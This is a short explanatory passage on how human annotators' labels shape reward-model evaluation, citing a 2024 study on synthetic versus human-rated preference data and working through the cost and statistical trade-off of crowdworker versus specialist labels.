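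Human annotators also produce the labels that developers use to test models, so their judgements determine which models count as good. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) found that reward models trained only on synthetic data generally did worse than those trained on human-rated data. The paper notes that its test data was also human-rated, which favoured the models trained on human-rated data.

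Label accuracy matters more for checking a model than for training one. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a labelling model is right 90% or 80% of the time on two-way choices. If the developer checks it against crowdworkers who are right 73% of the time, and their errors are independent of the model's, a 90% accurate model would agree with them on 68% of items and an 80% accurate model on 64%. With specialists who are right 95% of the time, the figures would be 86% and 77%. The developer would therefore need nearly six times as many crowdworker labels to distinguish the two accuracy levels with the same confidence. If a crowdworker's label costs $1.30, the developer could pay up to about $7.50 for a specialist's without spending more overall.
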